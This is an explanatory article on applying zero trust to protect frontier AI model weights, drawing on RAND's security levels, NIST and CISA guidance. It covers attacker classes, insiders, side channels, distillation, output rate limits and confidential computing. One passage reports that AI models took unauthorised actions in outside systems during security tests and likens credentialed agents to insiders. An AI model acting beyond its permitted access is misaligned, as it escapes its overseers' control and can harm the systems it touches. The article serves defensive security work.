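# Zero-trust security for frontier AI model weights

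## What zero trust means and where RAND's report places it

Zero trust is a principle of computer security under which no user, device or program gets access to anything merely because of where it sits on a network. The system checks every request, including those from inside the organisation. The idea came from ordinary corporate and government networks. It matters for AI because the weights of frontier models (models at or beyond the best capabilities of their time) are an unusually valuable target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to protect weights from attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states, and includes zero trust as one of many controls.

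### Why a stolen copy is permanent

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are the product of the developer's spending on chips, data and algorithms. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. To run the stolen copy, the thief needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to generate text. RAND put the cost of that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer's monitoring and usage limits don't apply to the stolen copy because they run on the developer's servers.

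A company can reset a stolen password but cannot undo the theft of model weights. The weights are a file, and once a copy is on someone else's machine, the developer can neither delete it nor find out how many further copies exist, so nearly all the useful security work has to happen before a copy leaves the developer's systems. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

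### From the perimeter to the single request

Organisations used to concentrate their defences at the edge of the network. Anyone who got past the firewall and login could reach a broad range of machines inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. An intruder who gets into the network can likewise move from machine to machine until they find something worth taking. Remote work and cloud services have added to the problem, since many organisations no longer have a single edge to defend.

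Zero trust shrinks the area in which people are trusted because they have already passed a check. It moves the check as close as possible to the resource being protected and repeats it for each new request. Under NIST's definition, the defender should also treat the network as already compromised, which security practitioners call "assume breach".

The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against relying on network perimeters in 2004, and John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" for this approach in 2010. Around the same time, a phishing campaign known as Operation Aurora compromised trade secrets at several leading US companies, including Google. Google responded with BeyondCorp, a project that rebuilt staff access so that being on the office network no longer conferred any privilege. In May 2021, a US executive order required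 federal agencies to draw up zero-trust plans.

Rose and colleagues break the principle into seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication needs securing, wherever it starts. A request from the company's own network must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Access to one resource does not carry over to another.
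4. A dynamic policy governs access. It draws on the requester's identity and the state of the device, and it may also draw on behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (who is asking) and authorisation (what they may do) come before access, and the system reassesses both as the session goes on.
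7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

The zero-trust tenets are meant as an ideal that few organisations will reach in pure form. They apply only to work inside an organisation or with its partners, not to anonymous or consumer-facing services. This leaves a gap for an AI company, because outsiders who query a model through its public interface can attempt distillation (training a new model on the first model's outputs). The company has only limited power to impose its internal policies on them.

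### How the system decides a request

Two components handle each request. The decision point determines whether to allow the connection, and the enforcement point, which sits in front of the resource, opens or closes it accordingly.

When a user asks for a file, the enforcement point forwards the request to the decision point. There, a "policy engine" applies the organisation's rules to data about the account and the device, including whether the device has current patches, unapproved software or known flaws. It can also use outside reports of current attacks. The engine grants or refuses access and logs the decision. A program called the "policy administrator" then instructs the enforcement point to open the path or keep it shut, and issues any credential the session needs. It can close the path mid-session if the engine withdraws its approval.

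This concentrates risk. An attacker who takes over the policy administrator can open paths that should stay closed, and an employee with permission to edit the rules can do much the same. NIST recommends monitoring both parts closely and logging and auditing every configuration change.

Organisations differ widely in how much of this they have built. The *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), grades them on four levels across five areas: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. CISA wrote the model for federal civilian agencies but encouraged private companies to use it too. RAND cites version 2.0, from April 2023, which is the latest. Three of the model's criteria illustrate the steps between levels. "Multifactor" here means a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a hardware key.

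| CISA level | Login | Permission | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Password or multifactor | Permanent, with periodic review | No visibility required |
| Initial | Multifactor, plus attributes such as location | Expires, with automated review | Some devices report their own state |
| Advanced | Phishing-resistant multifactor | By need and by session | Verified device data counts at first access |
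| Optimal | Continuous validation throughout | Just in time and just enough, by automation | Real-time risk analysis counts |

CISA calls "Traditional", the first row, a starting point and counts only the other three as stages of the journey to zero trust. An organisation at the Traditional level has in most respects not begun that journey. It sets least privilege once, when it creates the account, and enforces static rules by hand.

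### A stolen laptop, twice

Suppose an attacker holds a researcher's company laptop and valid login, and wants the weights of the newest model.

Under perimeter security, the only real check happens at the company's remote-access gateway. The laptop connects, and the gateway lets it in because the stolen login is valid. The attacker is now on the internal network and can search for storage servers. The server with the weights accepts the connection because it comes from inside the network, or because the researcher's whole department has standing permission to read from it, and the attacker starts copying the weights.

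Under zero trust, the request reaches an enforcement point in front of the weights. The login is valid, and the device check passes because the laptop belongs to the company and is patched. The policy engine then checks whether the researcher's work requires access to the weights. If it doesn't, the engine denies the request. It keeps denying requests as the attacker tries other servers, and each attempt is logged.

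If the researcher does work with the weights, the outcome is much less certain. The attacker would pass the identity, device and permission checks, so only context could reveal the intrusion, such as an odd hour, an unfamiliar location or a far larger transfer than this person has ever made. At CISA's Optimal level the researcher would have no standing permission either, so the attacker would have to obtain permission for a specific task without looking unusual. Rose and colleagues expect a system that weighs context to detect such an intruder sooner than a perimeter network would, but they concede that someone with a valid account and device may still get whatever that account is entitled to. In their example, an attacker with a human resources employee's login and machine may still reach the employee database.

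Zero trust therefore limits the laptops worth stealing to those whose users can access the weights. NIST similarly concludes that attackers will target accounts that already have access to what they want. If 500 people at a company may read the weights, even flawless zero trust leaves 500 laptops worth stealing. Reducing that number, or preventing even an authorised session from obtaining the whole file, requires controls designed for the weights themselves.

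### Three ideas close to zero trust

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. It is part of zero trust, but an organisation can practise it without the rest. An organisation with a perimeter network may give each account narrow permissions when the account is created and never review them, whereas zero trust requires repeated checks.

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose everything. A zero-trust network can lack this if every request runs through the same decision software, because a single zero-day in that software (a flaw the vendor has not yet found or fixed) may expose every resource behind it. RAND therefore sets a separate requirement for independent security layers, each meant to hold even if all the others have failed.

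Rose and colleagues note that a resource can be isolated by cutting it off from the network and allowing access only at a connected terminal, but they judge this too restrictive for most purposes. Isolation also rests on different reasoning from zero trust. If everyone in a sealed room may read everything stored there, trust again depends on location, and insiders and smuggled devices are still threats. RAND's list of attack methods includes digital access to isolated networks.

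### RAND's attackers and security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, with the rest mainly from national security and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real-world use, if several experts vouched for cases that are not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely.

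The experts scored how feasible each attack method is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company. RAND used these scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker it should thwart. It generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks, then adjusted the placements through further rounds of consultation. The table's attacker figures come from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up that reprints the definitions.

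| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Level meant to stop it | Zero-trust requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | CISA "Traditional" |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | CISA "Initial" |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with real access | SL3 | CISA "Advanced" |
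| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 | CISA "Optimal" |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | SL5 | Nothing further |

These levels are based on expert judgement. RAND describes the feasibility scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average, and says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

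### Where zero trust appears in the levels

The last column is the whole of RAND's explicit zero-trust requirement. The requirement is minimal at SL1, because CISA's Traditional level accepts a password alone. RAND's separate SL1 requirement for multifactor login is stricter. The zero-trust requirement becomes more demanding at SL2, and by SL4 it reaches Optimal, the most mature level CISA describes. SL5 has no new zero-trust entry, but organisations at that level must still meet all the lower-level requirements, including Optimal. Its main addition is complete isolation of the stored weights. RAND called SL5 unattainable in 2024. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a later RAND design study, argues that proven technology is enough to build isolated data centres for running models today.

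RAND lists all of these entries under "Security of Network and Other (Nonweight) Sensitive Assets". A separate category, "Weight Security", covers the storage and encryption of the weights, the interfaces to them, and who may use those interfaces. Some measures in that category would suit a zero-trust design very well, though RAND does not present them as zero trust. For instance, SL2 requires hardware keys for sensitive interactions with the weights, and SL3 calls for approval by more than one person.

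Other passages give the principle more weight. In its SL2 summary, RAND lists zero-trust architecture among the fundamentals that several experts considered critical for robust security at any level. In its SL3 summary, it describes "assume breach" without using the term, telling defenders to assume that attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities" because they are insiders, hold zero-days or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. At SL4, RAND extends this distrust to software assurances and general-purpose hardware wherever security depends on them.

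These passages make a fair case that zero-trust thinking runs through the upper levels, but this is an interpretation. RAND does not make zero trust its governing principle, and it concludes from the SL3 assumption that defence in depth is needed. The eight urgent priorities that RAND (2024) gives AI companies include fewer people with access to the weights, hardened interfaces and defence in depth, but not zero trust. RAND does name a central principle for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state explicitly that this principle is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up information so that few people hold all of it.

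### The 2024 guidance from the US and its allies

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states the principle for AI more directly. The agencies tell organisations to adopt a zero-trust mindset, one that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". They also recommend zero-trust frameworks for the architecture around an AI system. For the weights, they advise an access control system that admits only a small set of privileged users and requires two people to act together.

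Unlike RAND, the agencies wrote for organisations that run AI systems that others developed. They refer readers to a separate document for design and development. Their description fits a hospital or ministry running a purchased model on its own servers better than the company that trained the model. The following year, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published companion guidance on AI data security, also mainly for organisations that use AI systems.

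NSA and its partners divide the subject much as RAND does. They put their zero-trust advice in the sections on the deployment environment and its networks. In a separate list, "Protect model weights," they ask for hardened interfaces, hardware protections and aggressive isolation of the storage, and do not mention zero trust.

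## The argument from state-level attackers, and objections to it

The case for applying zero trust to model weights has four steps:

1. Capable states want the weights of frontier models, and one successful theft is enough.
2. Some attackers will get inside the company's network, however strong its perimeter.
3. Protection therefore must not depend on where in the network a request comes from.
4. Checking every access will then stop the theft, or at least contain it.

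RAND's report has evidence on every step of the argument, though it does not lay the argument out this way. The evidence is good for the second step and more indirect for the first. The fourth step is the weakest, because it assumes the thief will always meet a check and that the check will work.

### Whether states want the weights

RAND attributes neither of the two leaks it counts to a state, so the first premise rests on states' means and motive. States clearly have the means. According to press reports that RAND cites, US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on such operations. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. None of these figures is specific to AI, but Mahmood listed economic theft and espionage among the Chinese threats to American AI in written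 testimony to a US House committee in April 2026.

Another objection is that attackers have little motive to steal a model that will soon be out of date. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, raised this with Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report. Nevo replied that it depends on what the thief wants. In a contest between countries the advantage fades, though the theft may still save years for the country that is behind. Someone who wants to do serious harm with the model has no reason to care that the developer has a better one a few months later. One theft is enough for that purpose, since later improvements in security can't undo it.

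### How attackers get inside

Zero-days are one reason to expect intruders. RAND reports market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for them, has recorded an average of 30 a year used by attackers since 2014. That is a minimum, because some are never caught. One operation used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky.

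States can also collect zero-days in bulk. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China must report the flaws it finds to the government, which passes them to its offensive cyber units. RAND argues that a company needs a different kind of defence against an attacker with many zero-days. Monitoring software and a few backup defences may stop an attacker with 2 zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can use some of them against the monitoring software. Market prices are also a poor guide to what an attack costs a state, because it can reuse capabilities it has already paid for.

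Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a Russian espionage group, the attackers tampered with the update mechanism of widely used software. As Nevo described it to Rodriguez and Harris, 18,000 organisations installed a backdoor along with a routine update. The attackers then targeted more than 200 of them with further malware, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security firm FireEye. A perimeter gave little protection because the malicious code came from a supplier the victims trusted. Nevo thinks machine-learning software is more exposed than most because it uses an enormous number of outside components and few people audit the low-level code on AI chips.

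Insiders with access to the weights can leak them without breaking in. Nevo gives the example of a company that grants 50 people full access and is 98 percent confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The calculation assumes that the 50 act independently, and the 98 percent figure is illustrative. Even at 99.9 percent confidence in each person, a company that gives 500 people access has a 39 percent chance of at least one leak. RAND adds that recruiters can lie about who they are. An employee who thinks AI companies should be more open may agree to help someone who seems to share that view, without learning that a foreign state is behind the request.

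Once inside, attackers can stay for a long time. Investigators estimated that the SolarWinds attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. RAND's claim that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery is less well supported, because the study it cites measured how long a zero-day stays secret after an exploit developer finds it (a median of five years).

### How RAND scored the attacks

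Cases like these show that well-defended organisations get breached, but not how often. For that, RAND relied on its experts' feasibility scores. After a first round, it showed the experts the provisional results and then held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. It discarded opinions that documented cases contradicted.

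Each score stands for a range of chances of success. A 1 means up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The table gives the scores for methods that work through people.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (training an agent whom the company then hires) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
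| Organisational leverage (for example, pressure from an investor) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access (company leaders knowingly cooperate) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Each score describes one operation by the most capable actor in the class, against a company with roughly SL1 defences. "Success" means that the attack brings the operation closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. So the 4 for bribery at OC3 does not mean that a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance of stealing a model.

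Eight of the 38 methods, including candidate placement and organisational leverage, score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND draws attention to these eight because a company that plans for state attackers needs defences against them, which a company that plans only for criminals can reasonably leave out and may never have thought about.

A score of 1 also leaves an attacker some chance of success. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 5 percent per attempt, the chance is 40 percent. RAND notes in general terms that repeated attempts raise the odds, but it still treats a 1 as roughly infeasible in its rule for placing countermeasures.

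The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about supply chains, physical access, human intelligence and side channels (signals that a machine gives off as it works, such as its power use), and about OC4 and OC5 in general. So the scores are least reliable for the attackers this argument is about.

### What follows about location

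The sound part of the third premise is that, if some attackers will get inside the network, being inside it can't be a reason for trust. Network location still has value, though, because a perimeter that stops nine attackers in ten is worth having, and RAND's own SL5 depends on an isolated network.

Even isolation fails often enough that nobody should trust a request merely because it comes from an isolated machine. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks that test their own isolation record about 300 unintended communications a year with the outside.

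The breach of the US retailer Target shows how checking each request could provide the containment claimed in the fourth premise. The attackers first broke into a heating and ventilation contractor, used the contractor's access to enter Target's network, and moved on to systems holding customers' financial data. A heating contractor's account does not need that data, so there would have been good grounds for a working check to refuse access.

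### Where the checks fail

An authorised insider passes zero-trust checks, as would a thief with the right researcher's laptop. Monitoring may catch an insider who behaves oddly, but a careful employee whose job involves working with the weights looks legitimate because their access is authorised. The same is true of a state-trained agent whom the company has hired.

Companies now also have to check the identities of AI agents that work inside them, since the agents need credentials to do their work. The AI developer Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models had taken unauthorised actions in outside systems while pursuing tasks in security tests, and it described secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers of defence. Although those incidents involved other organisations' systems, an agent with valid access to a company's sensitive systems poses the same problem as a human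 insider, because it can misuse that access while using valid credentials.

Attackers can also take over the system that does the checking, and RAND gives several cases. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ gained access to 366 companies through Okta, a firm that manages logins for other organisations. The SolarWinds attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud. In a later attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service, intruders obtained a cryptographic key and made fake tokens for the accounts of dozens of organisations. Even a system that checks tokens correctly will accept a good forgery. RAND is also worried about "break glass" accounts, which give a few people, sometimes in legal or compliance departments, emergency access to all the encryption keys.

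Physical attacks bypass the policy engine's check, because someone who gets into a server room and attaches a device to a machine sends no request for the engine to evaluate. Encryption offers limited protection, since the device can record the password or key when a legitimate user uses it.

Side-channel attacks don't go through the check either. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of RSA, a common form of encryption that raises a number to a secret power. The computer does this by squaring repeatedly, with an extra multiplication wherever the secret has a binary digit of 1. Squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electricity, so an attacker who records the electricity use can read the secret digit by digit. According to RAND, many people consider the full weights too large to leak this way. But the key that decrypts them is tiny, and RAND cites researchers who used $3,000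 worth of equipment to extract keys from outside a room.

Finally, a check protects only the copy of the weights behind it. AI companies accumulate copies, such as backups, checkpoints left over from training and files that a researcher meant to delete, and a copy that the security team doesn't know about may have no check in front of it.

### Two, four and eight layers

RAND requires more than access checks, with two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Because each layer is meant to hold on its own, the security team must test each one separately. If any layer fails, the whole system counts as having failed, even if the remaining layers would have stopped the theft. The number of layers rises with the attacker's access to zero-days. RAND expects an SL3 attacker to have an occasional zero-day, an SL4 attacker to have many, and an SL5 attacker to produce new ones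 rapidly.

Adding layers of security helps much less if they are not independent. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of defeating any one layer and the layers are independent, the chance of defeating all of them is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the attacker can defeat every layer at once, for example through one administrator who has the keys to all of them, the overall chance of theft cannot fall below 5 percent, however many layers the company adds.

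Using several layers of security is a good defense against the failure of a single check. It is less convincing against insiders and suppliers, because the same engineers may build all eight layers on the same chips. RAND gives no calculation for its figures of two, four and eight layers, and it leaves each security team to decide what the layers should be.

### Whether any defence can stop the most capable states

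RAND cautiously describes SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart" most operations of the matching class, and SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them. If the optimists among its experts are right that the SL3 measures are enough against everyone, the extra layers and the step from "Advanced" to "Optimal" zero trust add little protection. All these measures only make the theft slower and more expensive if the pessimists are right that nothing seriously hinders OC5.

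Public evidence can't easily settle this dispute. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. That favours the pessimists, but outsiders have no way to check it. The experts also agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which ones provide the most protection, so the interviews don't show how much of the protection comes from zero trust.

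People also disagree about whether "state-proof" security is a coherent goal. In an online forum exchange, one participant defined it as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years, and roughly equated this with SL5. Another, who had worked in formal security, replied that no known measures could protect a file in regular use that well. This critic also expected companies to refuse the isolation and supply-chain requirements, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The first participant then clarified that "top-priority" meant one of China's three most important cyber operations of the year, not one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities overall, but the critic still thought the target unrealistic.

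The definition makes the goal coherent because it specifies an attacker, a period and a probability. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can achieve it. The goal is also more modest than "state-proof" suggests. If four companies held comparable models, all met this standard and each faced such an operation, the chance that at least one would lose its weights within two years would be between 34 and 59 percent, assuming the outcomes were independent.

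### Distillation through the public interface

Even a perfect defence of the weights would leave the model's answers exposed, because developers sell access to them. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused China-based companies of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against US developers. The campaigns had been running since at least late 2024, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The requests came through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, shared premium subscriptions and proxy networks that hid the requests' origin. The six accused companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim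 than saying it directed them.

Better identity checks would help against false accounts, but a paying customer with a genuine identity could still collect answers and train a model on them. Developers also cannot treat distillation as an attack in itself. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the major AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash series, and that academics commonly use the technique in research.

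Each request in such a campaign may be acceptable on its own, and the harm comes from millions of them together. The agencies therefore advise developers to look for unusual patterns across accounts, subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and share information with other companies. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods, and at SL3 it asks companies to add up suspicious behaviour across each user's sessions and all users. It lists this measure under weight monitoring, separately from its zero-trust entry.

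How much distillation weakens the argument depends on how good the copies are. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in an April memo that distilled models appear to match American ones on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, but do not replicate the originals' full performance (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Where a partial copy is good enough, a state has less reason to attempt a difficult theft. But the imitator still has to pay for training, and it learns only what the collected answers reveal. Someone with the weights has the whole model, including any abilities the developer blocks in the public version.

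### Research insights that leak without the weights

A rival could also learn the insights the developer used to build the model. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways to steal such insights and proposed five levels of protection, modelled on the levels for weights. Weights are one very large file, whereas an insight may exist at once in code, documents, chat messages and several people's heads. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal an insight, so they conclude that cyber controls alone are insufficient.

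Least privilege still helps because it limits how many people learn the insight, but no access check applies to what someone remembers. The two highest levels therefore include intensive vetting of staff and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of the measures could take years to prepare and need government support. An insight is only a partial substitute for stolen weights, since the thief still needs the chips and data to train a model. A state that already has both may find the insight easier to steal than the weights.

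## The controls on the weights and what they cost

A terabyte of model weights is too large to memorise and pass on in conversation, as someone could with a research insight, and it is hard to move out of a data centre unnoticed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from a US think tank, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" for this reason. Even if an insider or a thief passes the access check, the company has a second line of protection, because it can limit how much they get from any one request.

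### Using the weights without copying them

From SL3 upwards, RAND requires "permitted interfaces", which are restricted ways of using the weights that make copying difficult. Even authorised users can no longer read the file directly. RAND suggests three kinds of interface, and a security team may add others or reject any it finds too weak.

With reviewed functions, users can run only the few operations that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers get a function that accepts text and returns text. For researchers who want to train the model further, RAND proposes a pair of functions that hide the weights between the inputs and the final layer. One runs inputs through the model and returns the results of the final layer. The other takes the corrections the researcher wants at that layer and works backwards to the inputs.

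Reviewing such functions is harder than looking for a copy command, because even a function that returns a single weight can leak them all if a short program calls it repeatedly. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training), because they can write one whose score reveals the weights.

Capping output gives researchers more freedom. They may run any code on the server that holds the weights, but the results leave through a channel with a fixed limit. In RAND's example, one connection only carries code and data into the server, and another carries out at most 400 KB an hour, or about 110 characters a second, which is much faster than anyone reads.

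In an isolated room, engineers can run any code and see unlimited output. The computers have no outside connections, and security staff keep storage devices from going in or out. RAND thinks this is promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to scale. Its security depends on people being able to carry out very little in their memories or on paper, and RAND expects hidden digital devices to become harder to detect.

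Sometimes a company needs a full copy of the weights, for example to open a new data centre. Each copy needs separate approval from several people, including a senior executive.

### How much the limits let out

A thief doesn't need a model's whole weight file. Models still perform decently when each weight is cut to 4 bits, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND said that some frontier models had already reached 1 TB in 2024. If a file of that size uses 16 bits per weight, the two reductions together leave about 62 GB. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file, which here means 100 GB or less.

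The limits in this table come from RAND, which offers most of them as examples, not fixed requirements. The author calculated the other two columns, assuming that the thief uses the whole allowance and needs 100 GB.

| Limit | Output per year | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | About 29 years |
| SL3: 1% of the file per year | 10 GB | 10 years |
| SL3: 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | Over 8 years |
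| SL3: 1 GB a month, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 2 months |
| SL4: 5% of the file per year, all connections | 50 GB | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 2 months |

RAND's SL3 examples are inconsistent for a model of this size. Fifty researchers with quotas of 1 GB a month each could take out 60 percent of the file in a year, while the overall cap is 1 percent. The quotas would stay within that cap only if the model were at least 60 TB. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who controls 50 laptops, or the system that issues the accounts, could take out the same amount. A company that uses personal quotas therefore also needs a total cap.

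The SL4 limit is stronger because it covers every continuous connection out of the protected setup and because the hardware enforces it, for example through a cable that can't carry more data, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise the limit.

An SL5 company must still meet the SL4 limit on its network connections. SL5's own limit of 50 GB is twelve times higher, but it covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including discs and documents. Several people must approve each export, and no storage device may hold more than a hundredth of the weights. The approval process provides most of the protection, because the 50 GB limit alone would let the useful part of the weights out in two months.

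Rate limits also restrict legitimate use, and RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about them. Some thought they were extremely useful and need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. How much they interfere seems to depend on the work. The SL4 figure of 50 GB a year is roughly 400 tokens a second, at about four characters per token. That is plenty for a research team reading its results, but it would serve only eight customers at once if each received 50 tokens a second. A company could serve more customers by running many protected setups, each with its own cap, but an attacker who can draw on 100 of them gets 100 times the output.

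The approach also depends on dangerous models staying large. RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models gain the same capabilities.

### Fewer people, acting together

RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people may use the riskier interfaces:

- 100 people may run arbitrary code with capped output.
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 may make copies of the weights.

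Nobody has permanent access to the weights, and outside services have no access at all. If we are 99.9 percent confident in each person, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leaker falls from 39 percent when 500 people have access to about 10 percent with 100 people and 2 percent with 20.

Requiring two people to act together lowers the risk further. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least two of the 20 are dishonest is about 0.02 percent. The real risk is probably higher, since one recruiter may approach several colleagues and a busy approver may sign without looking. At SL3, RAND requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and it warns companies to close off shortcuts such as a "force submit" button. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they take effect. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, so that an attacker with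 several employees' laptops can't propose and approve a change overnight.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the trade-off, because a researcher who can use the model but not copy it is less of a risk. That seems right for work that fits the reviewed functions, but it doesn't help the engineers who need to see the weights themselves.

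### Confidential computing and the release of keys

Encryption protects a stored file, but a conventional chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. An administrator of the machine, or an attacker with the same powers, may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing runs the model in a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. RAND requires confidential computing at SL4 "when available".

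The owner of the weights needs evidence that the protected area is genuine before sending it a key. Attestation provides this evidence. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a technical post by the chip company, describes the process:

1. The machine that will run the model asks an external key server for the decryption key.
2. Software in the protected area collects signed evidence from the processor and the AI chip and sends it to the key server.
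3. A verification service compares the evidence with known good values and the owner's rules. It may pass part of the check to a service run by the chip's manufacturer.
4. If the evidence is good, the key server issues a token, which the software in the protected area exchanges for the key.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory only.

The weight control closest to zero trust requires a machine to show what it is running before it receives the key to the weights, even if it is in the company's own data centre. The design treats the operating system and the cloud provider as untrusted, but the owner must still trust the chipmaker and whoever runs the key server.

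RAND's conditions are stricter than NVIDIA's process. RAND wants the key generated inside the protected area and stored nowhere else, whereas NVIDIA's key server fetches the key from an outside store, which an attacker could target. RAND also requires protection against physical attack and says the area should run only audited, signed code that returns nothing but the model's response.

Current chips have other shortcomings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the machine's main processor for memory isolation and code verification, and that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover. It also describes "composition attacks", in which a compromised machine runs a series of permitted operations that together leak the weights. One remedy is firmware that accepts operations only in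 an approved order. Another is to bundle operations into larger units that the company has checked for leaks.

NVIDIA acknowledges that attestation does not fix flaws in the application it verifies. IAPS says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and that outside researchers struggle to study it because the designs are secret.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement if implemented correctly, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. NVIDIA now publishes a reference design for confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

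### Isolation and special hardware at SL5

RAND offers two ways to store weights at SL5. One is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects companies to use for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. The other is a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules hold a secret key and use it on request without releasing it. RAND's version would hold the entire model, and its hardware would allow only fine-tuning and generating answers. RAND expected all production use to run on such devices but knew of none in 2024. One of the problems it left open was how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the answers and training signals the device returns. The reviewed functions at SL3 return the same kinds of output, so they may have this weakness too.

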